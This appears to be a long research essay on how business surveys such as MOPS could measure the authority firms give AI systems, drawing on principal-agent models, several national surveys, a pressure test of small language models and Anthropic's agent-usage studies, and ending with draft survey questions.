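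The result can depend on who answers. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 percent. Forecasts differ more than reports about the present, but a plant manager and a machine operator could easily disagree about whether anyone really checks what the software does. A private team can ask both the same question, whereas the Bureau collects one form per plant or company. A panel is therefore the best place to start, even for people who want an official question, because the team could give the Bureau evidence on how respondents understood it.

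## Where the comparison between a plant manager and an AI system holds and fails

The decision-right items make sense because headquarters can give a decision to a plant manager and take it back. They can describe an AI system only if it is in a similar position, and some differences between a manager and an AI system would change what an answer means.

### What the two have in common

Suppose a company lets an AI agent reorder spare parts. The agent may spend up to $5,000 per order and buy only from approved suppliers, and a buyer can cancel an order until it ships. A plant manager with an approval threshold works under much the same arrangement. In both cases, someone with more authority has delegated a task, set limits and kept the power to step in, but knows less about the details. The plant manager knows which lathe is about to fail, and the agent has compared 400 price lists that nobody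 in purchasing has opened.

Neither a plant manager nor an AI system receives complete instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent must ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. A head office that tells a plant manager to cut costs by 5 percent leaves just as much open. Kolt, a legal scholar, therefore analyses AI agents with the economic theory of principal and agent, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who has information, and perhaps aims, that the principal doesn't share.

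Some companies already manage AI agents rather like junior staff. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), the briefing from the MIT CISR interviews, describes One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty agents at work in early 2026. Its marketing teams review the customer lists an agent draws up before each campaign, and may give it more freedom as they gain confidence, much as headquarters might raise a new plant manager's spending limit. The company approved the material about itself, so the example shows what a careful firm can do rather than common practice.

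### Who decides when a person signs

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a subordinate can control decisions that only his superior has the right to make. The two must choose one of several projects that look alike at first. At least one project would do serious harm, so neither will choose blindly. With probability E the superior learns what every project is worth, and with probability e the subordinate does.

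If the superior knows, she picks her favourite project whatever he proposes. If only he knows, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it does her some good and a blind choice might not. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore in effect decides with probability (1 − E) × e, which measures his real authority. The payoffs are

superior's payoff = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of her effort

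subordinate's payoff = E × β × b + (1 − E) × e × b − cost of his effort

B is the superior's gain from her favourite project, and b is the subordinate's gain from his. α is the share of B she can expect when his favourite goes ahead, and β is the share of b he can expect when hers does. When α = 1, his favourite is always as good for her as her own. The first term in each line covers the cases where she knows, and the second covers those where only he does. Effort lowers both their payoffs, and the reduction grows steeply as E or e approaches 1.

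In this case, the superior is a pricing manager at one of two firms, and the subordinate is an AI system that proposes price changes for her approval.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager knows the right price (E) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| AI system finds a price worth proposing (e) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Manager's own choice goes ahead (E) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| AI system's choice goes ahead ((1 − E) × e) | 0.08 | 0.76 |
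| Neither knows, and the price stays | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Who has formal authority | Manager | Manager |
| Honest answer to "who decides?" | A person | A person |

The AI system has more than nine times as much real authority in Firm 2, yet both firms give the same answer.

Firm 2 is not necessarily badly run. Suppose B is $100,000 and α is 0.7. Before the cost of her effort, the manager in Firm 2 can expect $73,200 (0.2 × $100,000 + 0.76 × $70,000). If she studied prices until E reached 0.9, she could expect $96,650. If the extra study cost more than the $23,450 difference, she would do better to keep approving what the software proposes.

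Authority can also shift to the software without anyone deciding to shift it. The manager gains less from knowing more as the software gets better at finding prices or its choices get closer to what she wants, because her gain is proportional to (1 − α × e) × B. With e at 0.95, raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts this gain by more than half, from 0.335 × B to 0.145 × B. She would then check less, so E would fall and the software's real authority would rise, even though her job description stayed the same.

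A subordinate in the model who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. One way an AI system can differ is by making a confident proposal without any basis. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, warns that such work gets less scrutiny because it looks polished. If the pricing system always proposes something, its proposals in Firm 2 go through with probability 0.80 rather than 0.76. In the additional 4 percent of decisions, neither the manager nor the software had good grounds, which undermines the manager's reason for approving proposals she hasn't seen.

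The other difference is in effort. A human subordinate works harder to find good projects when his superior interferes less, because he is more likely to get his way. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior may gain by overloading herself, because this commits her to interfering less. An AI system doesn't work harder when its reviewer is busy, so on this reasoning a company should check it more closely than an equally competent person.

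### When the AI system has the final say

The effort problem comes back when an employee works alongside the AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model so that the AI system works for the company and finds the company's preferred option with probability E. The employee has her own preferences, like a truck driver who wants to go through a friend's town for lunch. The company decides who has the final say. The employee then chooses how much effort to spend learning about the options, and whoever lacks the final say reports what they have found.

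Three assumptions matter most. The AI system costs nothing extra per decision, everyone knows how reliable it is, and it always picks the company's favourite when it finds it. The company's payoff is

if the employee has the final say: e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

if the AI system has the final say: E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The employee's effort e depends on who has the final say. She gains (1 − E × β) × b from learning about the options if she has it, but only (1 − E) × b if the AI system does. Since β is at most 1, she never works harder when the AI system has the final say, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel", as the economists put it.

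The table gives an example with E = 0.6, β = 0.5 and b = 1, where an effort of e costs the employee e²/2.

| | Employee has the final say | AI system has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's effort (e) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Employee's choice goes ahead | 70% | 16% |
| AI system's choice goes ahead | 18% | 60% |
| Nothing happens | 12% | 24% |
| Company's payoff if α = 0.9 | 0.81 × B | 0.74 × B |
| Company's payoff if α = 0.7 | 0.67 × B | 0.71 × B |

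A company whose employee largely shares its aims should leave her in charge, even though the AI system's choices, when it has any, are better for the company. The AI system should have the final say only if α is below about 0.78. The company might even prefer a less reliable AI system, to keep the employee alert. With α at 0.9 and the same cost of effort, an AI system with the final say must find the best option more than 89 percent of the time before the company does better than with no AI. That figure is extreme because the example implies that an employee working alone always finds a good option, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on that assumption.

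A question about who has the final say would be informative here, because the AI system's choice goes ahead in 18 percent of cases in one column and 60 percent in the other, and a truthful respondent would answer differently for each. The same question did not distinguish the two pricing firms. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether companies differ mainly in the rules they set or in how closely people check.

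Later work has drawn different conclusions from this model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI lowers the cost of carrying out tasks, people's effort to verify the results becomes the scarce input. That would make E the quantity to track. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites the model in support of an "automation trap", in which firms rationally give workers too little authority over decisions that AI supports. That is hard to reconcile with the original result, which gives firms a reason to leave authority with workers.

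### One system in two places

The MOPS items on where decisions are made let respondents choose the plant, headquarters or both. The reasoning is that knowledge is held in particular places, so it matters who is near it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this reasoning. A café manager who knows what the neighbourhood likes should control her shop as long as nobody can transfer that knowledge to the franchise's head office. Once AI turns it into data that head office can hold, she loses that advantage.

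What remains is the gain from coordination. In their model it is better for headquarters to control two shops if

λ > 1 + 3a

where λ is how many times more a manager's investment yields when headquarters directs both shops together, and a is the share of that investment's value she could realise alone. If she could realise a fifth, coordination would have to raise the yield by more than 60 percent. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so headquarters may be the better place even below it. The economists predict less autonomy for local managers.

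Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters holds much unwritten knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could spread headquarters' knowledge, letting a restaurant owner forecast demand as well as a chain does. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether AI centralises or decentralises decisions. The MOPS finding that predictive analytics is associated with more decisions at headquarters supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, but it concerns older technology and may not be causal.

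If both economists' forces are at work, the location items are still useful because they would show which is stronger. The case is harder when a single system advises everyone. Suppose twelve plants set their own prices and all twelve managers accept the same model's recommendations. Each manager ticks "only at this establishment", so the company looks highly decentralized, even though one model in effect sets all the prices.

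Managers who follow the same AI system's recommendations may all tick the box for local control, but this problem is older than AI, since twelve managers who follow the same franchise manual also tick it. A manual changes when someone at headquarters rewrites it, whereas a model's recommendations can change with each night's sales data. People at the plant or at headquarters still control the system's settings and can switch it off, so the survey's question about where decisions are made has an answer if it is about these powers.

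### A right that the law doesn't recognise

An AI system can't hold a decision right in law. Kolt quotes the standard American summary of agency law, which defines agency as a relationship between two persons and requires the agent to consent to act. *HAIF* adds that nobody can hold an AI system accountable in any meaningful legal or organisational sense. A respondent who reads "who decides?" as a legal question will therefore always name a person.

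A plant manager's right to decide is also weaker than it looks. Aghion and Tirole allow for a contract that gives a subordinate an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that this is impossible inside a firm because the boss can always overturn a subordinate. In their view, formal authority exists only at the top, and delegation is an informal promise that lasts only as long as it suits both sides. MOPS questions have never covered legal rights. A plant manager who ticks "only at this establishment" for hiring is reporting a practice that headquarters could end at any time, and an answer about software would report the same kind of practice.

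The analogy is weaker in explaining why delegation lasts. Headquarters hesitates to overrule a plant manager partly because she would then trust it less and show less initiative. Overruling a pricing system breaks no promise to it, so its authority has to rest on other things, such as the information it has, the manager's lack of time and the difficulty of undoing what it has done.

Aghion and Tirole describe a variant, contingent delegation, that fits this last case. The subordinate acts without approval, and the superior may stop him afterwards at a cost. Suppose that reversing a published price costs $20,000 in refunds and staff time. The company will then reverse a mistake that would lose it $50,000 but not one that would lose it $10,000. The software in effect has an approval threshold of $20,000 that nobody set. As the staff who once set prices move on, reversal gets more expensive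 and the threshold rises.

The law also gives companies a reason to keep a person formally in charge. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that a principal who fails to supervise an agent that causes harm can be liable for negligent supervision. The company One New Zealand deploys an AI agent only if a named business owner answers for its results. The chief financial officer, for example, was the owner of an agent that reconciles accounts. This is good practice, but if every well-run company does it, they will all give the same answer to a survey question about responsibility, which makes the question useless for measurement.

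### Limits that the supplier sets

Headquarters sets a plant manager's limits and can change them, but a company that rents an AI model sets only some of the model's limits. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements calls this arrangement "stacked delegation". The supplier shapes the model in training, the company writes the instructions, and the employee asks the questions. The company and the employee can steer the model only within the range that training has left.

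Park tested how wide that range is with 20 business dilemmas. In one, a food plant finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must choose between halting production and continuing while it monitors. Park asked each model for a recommendation 50 times, then repeated the question with added pressure, such as a warning that the company would probably go bankrupt within months unless it cut costs. Park then checked whether the pressure moved the majority from the cautious option to the other one.

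| Model | Cases where pressure reversed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before the supplier's training in instructions and values | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 5 of 57 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The number of cases differs because only dilemmas in which the model at first preferred the cautious option count. The two Llama rows are the most informative because they compare one model before and after training. In a second test, Llama ranked five groups with a stake in a decision. The same training reduced how often it put shareholders first from 69 to 28 percent and raised how often it put customers first from 8 to 42 percent.

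Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, and all the models were small and are now outdated. A company that supplied pages of context might have changed their responses more. Many companies would also welcome a model that refuses to approve contaminated food. Even so, if a bank's credit model will not recommend some kinds of loan, and the bank can neither see nor change the reason, some of the authority over lending lies outside the bank.

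Like an AI system, a plant manager brings outside limits to the job. She obeys safety law, and an engineer in her position may refuse to sign off a design that breaks professional standards, whatever headquarters wants. A company can change its AI supplier, as it can replace a manager, or it can run a model on its own computers and retrain it. The comparison fails because an AI system's limits are harder to see. Headquarters can read the safety law and ask the engineer for her reasons, but suppliers don't publish all the priorities they train into a model and can change them from one version to the next. None of the MOPS boxes for where a decision is made fits one that a supplier has partly made.

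### Ten thousand decisions and one signature

Most decisions that MOPS covers, such as introducing a new product or giving a large raise, are fairly rare, but a retailer's software may reset ten thousand prices in a night. A manager who spent five seconds on each price would need almost 14 hours, so her approval can't mean that she considered each one.

Aghion and Tirole's model includes a superior with many subordinates. Her total attention, m × E for m subordinates, determines how much of a burden an extra hour of checking is. She stops checking when that burden equals the gain, (1 − α × e) × B. If an AI system's skill doesn't depend on how closely she watches, the gain is the same however many systems she oversees, so she divides a fixed amount of attention among them. A manager who knows the right answer 90 percent of the time for each of two systems will know it only 20 percent of the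 time for each of nine. With e at 0.8, each system's real authority rises from 0.08 to 0.64, although she still signs for all of them.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another variant, the superior investigates a proposal only after receiving it, and delay reduces the profit. The sooner the product will be obsolete, the sooner she stops investigating and approves. A price that lasts one night leaves almost no time for checking. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), companies still have to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

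A company may have good reason to leave some of an AI agent's decisions unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of how many actions to leave unreviewed, given the cost of a review and the expected harm from an unchecked action. Harm grows with the unreviewed share because unchecked errors feed into later actions. In the paper's example, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78 percent if the harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, 8 percent if the harm is four-fifths of that cost, and zero if the harm exceeds it. These figures are illustrative and don't come from data, but they suggest that the natural quantity to measure is a share, whereas the MOPS items ask respondents to choose one box.

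People may also check AI work differently from a colleague's. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, summarises an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which 1,261 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told each manager that the documents were written by an AI tool, an "AI team member" called Alex-3, or a human colleague called Alex. On average the label made no significant difference. But among managers whose companies already had AI employees, those told that Alex-3 had written the documents monitored the work 16 percent less than those told that a tool had. They also relied more on further reviews by others and placed more of the responsibility on the AI.

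About 23 percent of the managers said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart. If that share held among the 813 usable responses, the subgroup had roughly 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The effect appeared only in this subgroup and not in the sample as a whole, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it held up, it would matter for measurement, because a company's own vocabulary would affect how much real authority its software has. The extra reviews might not make up for the weaker checking. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors share the gain from checking, each may leave it to the others, and the subordinate can end up with more freedom.

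Routine approval is already a problem in companies run entirely by people. Aghion and Tirole open with the example of top executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Routine approval also distorts the index of decentralization when a plant whose requests always succeed ticks "both". AI makes the problem larger by increasing the number of decisions.

When several plants rely on one AI system, their errors are less independent than those of separate plant managers. If ten managers each have an independent 5 percent chance of misreading the market, the chance that all ten do so together is about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on one model with the same error rate, the chance is one in twenty. Two companies whose software has equal real authority, measured decision by decision, can therefore face very different risks, depending on how many systems they use.

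Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority with questionnaires and with counts of how often superiors overrule subordinates, and both methods carry over to software. They warn that the counts need correcting because subordinates who expect a refusal don't ask. Counts for a pricing model retrained on past approvals have the same flaw, since the model will stop proposing prices its supervisor rejects, and overrides will become rarer even though the supervisor's preferences now shape every price. But a company can keep each version of the model and rerun an old one on today's data to see what it would have proposed. Nobody can recover the requests a plant manager decided not to make.

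## Other surveys that ask who or what decides

MOPS respondents report where a decision is made. Since the 1960s, other researchers have been asking who makes it. Their questionnaires are easier to extend to AI, because AI can be added to a list of possible decision-makers.

### The last person who must agree

The Aston Group, led by Derek Pugh at the Birmingham College of Advanced Technology (Aston University from 1966), measured the structure of organisations between 1961 and 1970. It used graded scales, whereas earlier researchers had mostly noted whether a feature was present or absent. To measure centralization, the group took a standard list of 37 recurring decisions and identified the last person who had to agree to each one before anyone could legitimately act. It scored each decision by that person's level in the hierarchy, from the shop floor to a body above the chief executive.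 A higher total meant a more centralized organisation.

Suppose a buyer picks a valve supplier, the purchasing manager has to agree, and the finance director receives a copy of the order. Under the Aston rule, the purchasing manager counts as the decider. The rule always produces a single decider, so it avoids the vague middle answer "both" that the MOPS form allows.

The rule also works when a program proposes the order and the purchasing manager must agree, because she is still the decider. If the program orders valves without anyone's agreement, there is no last person, and the scale has no level for that. Adding a level called "nobody has to agree" would cover that case, but the rule would still capture only formal authority.

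The group also measured autonomy, based on the decisions an organisation could make without going to an outside body such as a parent company. In an article on autonomy, Brock describes centralization and low autonomy as the main parts of a single Aston dimension, "concentration of authority". Hinings and colleagues repeated the work in nine manufacturing organisations, a very small sample, and found a grouping that closely matched the original. Organisations that depended more on others scored higher on concentration of authority.

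Marsh (1992), in *A Research Note*, applied the centralization scale to 48 Japanese manufacturers and found that more automated firms were more centralized. Part of this could come from the Aston scoring rule, which scores a decision by the last person who had to agree to it. Suppose a machinist used to choose the cutting speed for each job, and an automated line now runs at a speed that an engineer set last year. The last person who had to agree is now the engineer, so the score rises, even though the engineer decided once and the machine has repeated that decision ever since. A survey about AI that used the same rule would have the same difficulty when an AI acts on standing instructions.

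### How far a plant manager decides alone

Colombo and Delmastro (2004), in *Delegation of Authority In Business Organizations*, studied Italian plants and graded how far the plant manager decides alone. Researchers who use such grades need not assume that the middle one lies exactly halfway between the ends, as the MOPS index does for "both". Colombo and Delmastro used an ordered probit, a statistical model in which each plant has an unobserved degree of freedom:

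freedom = effect of the plant's measured traits + effect of its unmeasured traits + chance

The respondent reports only a grade, and the model estimates the boundaries between grades from the data. Suppose there are three grades, with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.8, and the random term is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that two plants differ only in their measured traits, which add up to 0.3 for one and 1.0 for the other.

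| | Headquarters decides | Manager decides, headquarters approves | Manager decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant at 0.3 | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| Plant at 1.0 | 7% | 35% | 58% |

Here the middle grade covers everything from −0.5 to 0.8. If the boundaries were closer together, fewer plants would fall between them, and the same answer would cover a narrower range of freedom. The researchers modelled unmeasured traits, such as an unusually trusted manager, as random effects.

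They found that delegation depended on the complexity of the plant's operations and organisation, its communication technologies, its ownership, and the parent company's product mix. It also depended on the kind of decision, so a single question about AI on a short official form may not be enough, since the answer for pricing may be a poor guide to the answer for hiring.

Grades of this kind would suit software that can have more or less freedom, provided they can be ranked on a single scale. In some cases that is doubtful. For example, one firm might have a person approve every price in advance, but she approves them all in a batch. Another might publish prices immediately and let a person reverse them, and she reverses one in twenty. The first arrangement looks stricter on paper, but it probably gives the software more influence.

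### The Canadian grid, with a column for software

The most useful precedent is question 19 of Statistics Canada's *2005 Workplace and Employee Survey* (2005): "Who normally makes decisions with respect to the following activities?" Its twelve rows list activities, from the daily planning of individual work to product development. Its six columns list possible deciders: a non-managerial employee, a work group, a work supervisor, a senior manager, the business owner, and an individual or group outside the workplace. Respondents tick every column that applies.

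The survey was mandatory. Statistics Canada sent the form in advance so respondents could look things up, and an interviewer then collected the answers by telephone. Workplaces with ten or fewer employees skipped the question before the grid but answered the grid, and the survey had no screening question about headquarters. A single-site company, which the MOPS decision-right items exclude, could therefore report how its owner, supervisors and staff shared decisions. Dixon's study of robots used two of the grid's twelve rows.

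Statistics Canada also asked about new technology, including whether it had changed the number of managers. But respondents had no way to report that the technology itself had taken over one of the twelve decisions. A seventh column would let them. An invented plumbing wholesaler might fill in four of the rows like this, leaving the columns for work groups and outsiders empty:

| Decision | Employee | Supervisor | Senior manager | Owner | Software |
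|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily planning of individual work | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Purchase of necessary supplies | | | | | ✓ |
| Filling vacancies | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Choice of production technology | | | | ✓ | |

The respondent ticked software in three of the four rows, but ticked it alone in only one. That row is the easiest to interpret, because the respondent could have ticked a person as well and didn't. A row with two ticks is as vague as an answer of "both" on the MOPS form. For vacancies, the software may rank applicants for the manager to choose from, or it may hire the temporary staff while the manager hires everyone else.

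Asking who "normally" decides can also hide who controls most of the spending. Suppose the software places 95 of every 100 orders, at about $200 each, and the owner handles the other five, at about $20,000 each. A respondent who ticks "software" would be correct, but the owner controls about $100,000 of the $119,000 spent. MOPS respondents who report an approval threshold would at least show that someone else decides on large orders.

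A new row for "Changing the rules that the software follows" would be as informative as a new column, because somebody makes that decision too. If the wholesaler's supplier sets those rules, the respondent can tick the existing column for an outside individual or group. No MOPS answer covers that case. Adding both the column and the row would raise the number of boxes from 72 to 91, which is a lot to get through on the telephone.

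The same form has a question about formal authority. Workplaces with a grievance system reported who had "final authority" to settle disputes, with management, a joint committee and an outside arbitrator as the options. Statistics Canada did not ask both who normally decides and who has final authority for the same decision, so researchers can't count the workplaces where the two differ. For AI, that count would be more useful than either answer alone.

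### Software that manages workers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran the first survey of employers to give representative figures from several countries on software that does managers' work. Interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers between June and August 2024, at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) analyse the answers in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, and the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises them.

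The managers reported whether their firm had software for any of 15 uses. Four were for instructing workers, such as allocating schedules, seven were for monitoring them, and four were for evaluating them, such as setting targets or penalizing poor performance.

| Firms with at least one tool to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
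| monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The survey behind these figures covers tools that "fully or partially automate" a managerial task, and even tools that only collect data. The tools need not involve AI. Software that sends a rota straight to the staff and software that drafts one for a supervisor to rewrite both count as allocating schedules, and a plain time clock counts as monitoring. The OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition, so they don't show that software has taken over much of middle management.

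Some of the other answers to the OECD survey concern authority more directly. Sixty percent of the managers who used the tools thought their own decisions had improved, and they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. The gain in autonomy seems at odds with the MOPS finding that heavier users of predictive analytics leave fewer decisions to local managers. The two surveys may measure different things, since a manager who no longer has to ask a colleague for figures can feel freer even if headquarters takes over her pricing. The OECD survey records only the managers' views, so it doesn't show whether their workers thought the manager or the software was in charge.

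When asked about problems, 28 percent of users mentioned unclear accountability after a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they couldn't follow the logic of the software's "decisions or recommendations". That phrase again combines decisions with recommendations, which a survey of authority would need to separate. A manager who can't tell who is accountable may also be unable to tell who decided. A survey about AI should therefore offer "don't know" as an answer, and the share of respondents choosing it would be a useful result.

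Software to sanction poor performance was less common than software to reward good performance, at 14 percent versus 23 percent across all six countries. If firms are more cautious about decisions that can hurt someone, a survey that asked only about harmless decisions would overstate how much they let software decide, so a survey should ask about both kinds.

### The British copy of MOPS

The Management and Expectations Survey, run by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), is closely related to MOPS. It is voluntary and covers firms with at least ten employees in most industries. In the wave that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, the ONS sampled about 55,000 businesses and added a module on AI and other technologies. Firms reported whether they used AI, why, and what held them back, but the module doesn't cover who decides.

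According to ONS (2025), 9 percent of firms used AI in 2023. The share was 17 percent in another ONS release, which also counted firms that had only tested AI. The form defined AI as technology that can learn from data and perform "tasks usually done by humans". Its examples included medical diagnostic tools, which usually advise a doctor, and self-driving vehicles, which steer themselves. A firm that used either would give the same answer.

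Among firms planning to adopt AI, 42 percent intended to automate tasks that workers did. But plans to adopt AI only weakly predicted adoption. The statisticians traced some of the firms into a later survey, where 38 percent of those that had planned to adopt AI in 2024 reported doing so, against 27 percent of those that had not planned to. The traced firms were better managed than average, so the figures may not hold for all firms. Still, a survey of authority should ask what AI systems decide now rather than what managers expect them to decide next year.

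Researchers have used the module mainly to study which firms adopt AI. *More than just plug and play* (2026), which uses data on firms that answered more than one wave, reports that firms with higher initial management scores were more likely to adopt AI but no more likely to adopt robots or specialised software. Practices for measuring performance mattered most. Any comparison of decision rights in firms with and without AI would have to account for management differences that existed before adoption.

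The ONS also asks about AI in a more frequent survey of business conditions. The share of firms with ten or more employees that used AI rose from 12 percent in late 2023 to 35 percent by June 2026. That month the ONS introduced a question on how extensively firms use it. Only 10 percent of AI users answered "extensively", and larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure. A respondent at a large company who can't judge how much AI the company uses is unlikely to know who checks the output.

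### Recommending and deciding

None of these surveys of software measures how often AI recommends and how often it decides. Organisations do make that distinction in their internal documents. The University of Warwick's *Scheme of Delegation and Decision Making Authorities* (2019) has separate columns for who holds final authority over an issue, who recommends or signs off beforehand, and the limit in pounds. If universities and companies start to list AI systems in such schemes, researchers could count how many have final authority and how many only recommend, though this would cover only formal rights.

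The American College of Cardiology's *Governance Decision Chart* has definitions that a survey could borrow. Someone with the right to recommend may initiate an action for others to consider. Someone with the right to approve may adopt a proposal, amend it, disapprove it or send it back. Asking a manager who supervises software how her last 100 decisions were split among these four outcomes would be better than asking "do you approve its output?", because she could estimate the split.

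### What usage records show

Records of what people and AI systems did can supply such counts without relying on anyone's memory. The largest published studies come from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic has conflicting commercial interests, because customers like to hear that they remain in control, but the company earns more if they hand over more work. Outsiders can't check the figures because the underlying conversations are private.

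Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This shows that some users leave the agent alone for longer, but time is a poor measure of authority. An agent can spend 45 minutes renaming files according to a rule without deciding anything, and another can decide to issue a refund in three seconds.

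The figures on approval and interruption are closer to the decision-right items. By default, users must approve each action. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work after each user message), compared with 5 percent for new users. The company sees this as a change in how people supervise, from approving beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because people who dislike handing over control stop using the product before their 750th session.

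Not every interruption is an override, in which a person changes or rejects what the system decided. Users supplied missing context or a correction in only 32 percent of interruptions, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. If the same mix held for experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in roughly 3 percent of turns. A survey can't measure this rate as precisely. A low rate may also mean either that the agent does what the user wants or that the user isn't checking.

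The company also sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Each action counts once, so the busiest agents affect this figure most. If one closely supervised agent makes 900 small edits and ten unsupervised agents take ten actions each, a person is involved in 90 percent of the actions but with only one of the eleven agents. The records can also miss a person who reviews the result later in the customer's own system, which would make the customer look less careful than it is.

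Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who decides. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do and when it is finished) and execution (how to do it), and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

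The user's combined share depends on how many decisions of each kind a session contains. If she makes 70 percent of planning decisions and 20 percent of execution decisions, she makes 30 percent of all decisions in a session with 5 planning and 20 execution decisions, but 45 percent in a session with 10 of each. Reporting the two kinds separately was therefore sensible, and an index for AI decision rights could do the same.

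Credit for a decision can also go to the wrong party. In the earlier study, the agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. A user who picks one of three options has made a planning decision, but the agent chose which options to offer. Park's argument that whoever frames the alternatives can gain real authority applies here, so the 70 percent may overstate how much users decide.

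The researchers compared these shares with the number of actions the agent took after each instruction. It took about 8 where the user kept most of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made most of the planning decisions, so the classifier's results agree, at least in direction, with a simple count of actions. But the number of actions also rose with the user's expertise, from about 5 per instruction for novices to 12 for experts. An expert who specifies exactly which rules an accounting script must enforce may set off a long chain of work while leaving few decisions to the agent, so a long chain doesn't always mean that the user has given up authority.

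Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, published a similar analysis in *AI Agent Autonomy*. Its researchers joined Claude Code records to data on the code that teams submitted, and focused on the longest turns. They chose a threshold for what counts as autonomous without trying to define autonomy. The company has an interest in showing managers that such measurements are useful, but its approach usefully connects an agent's activity to what the team then did with the work, which a model developer usually can't see.

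All of these records cover a user and an agent but leave out other people in the firm. A junior programmer may accept everything the agent writes while a senior colleague, who can refuse it, reviews every line before release. The agent's logs would then show almost no supervision. In another firm, the programmer may question each step and still have no say in whether the product ships. The logs don't contain the approval thresholds and reporting lines that MOPS and the World Management Survey were built to record.

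They also leave out many of the cases that matter most. The study of decisions excluded sessions that run without a person present, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. Nearly half of the actions in the customer sample were in software engineering, where tests catch many mistakes and most changes can be undone. Hiring, credit and pricing decisions, which worry people most, made up little of the sample. To learn how its own software handles those decisions, a firm would need its own records of each proposal, each final choice and who made it.

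## Draft questions on human and AI authority, and how to test them

Where a firm keeps no such records, or won't share them, researchers have to ask its managers. The MOPS items are a reasonable starting point. But if a survey team just replaced "headquarters" with "AI" in the Census Bureau's questions, managers would misread some and could answer others truthfully without revealing much. The wording of the revised questions below is illustrative. No statistical agency has proposed it and nobody has tried it on respondents, so the testing plan matters as much as the wording.

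### Decisions worth listing

The decision-right items cover hiring, raises of at least 10 percent, new products, prices, advertising and capital purchases. Most of these decisions are rare, so if a survey team kept the list and asked whether AI makes each one, a plant might answer no every time even though software assigns every job to a machine, reorders every part and scraps every faulty casting.

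The draft should leave out decisions about new products and advertising. In the 2015 trial interviews, Pick and Brennan found that some plants struggled with a question about the design of new products because their product hardly changes, and others because every order is different. Small makers of custom goods found it hard to generalise more generally, as they saw their answers as "job specific". Questions about frequent decisions should suit them better, since a shop that makes fifty kinds of bracket still has to schedule its machines every day.

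The hiring question should stay, but it should ask about rejecting applicants, because software can reject most of them while a manager still truthfully reports that she makes every appointment. With this change, the answers will no longer be exactly comparable with answers to the old question.

The repaired list has six decisions:

- which job applicants to turn down
- whether to give an employee a raise of at least 10 percent
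- what prices to charge
- which materials and supplies to buy
- which job runs next on which machine
- whether to pass or scrap a finished product

The last two correspond to production scheduling and quality control, two of the six functions for which McElheran and colleagues helped the Bureau measure reliance on AI in 2021. If one form included questions about both reliance and authority, a researcher could see whether plants that rely heavily on AI for inspection also let it decide what to scrap.

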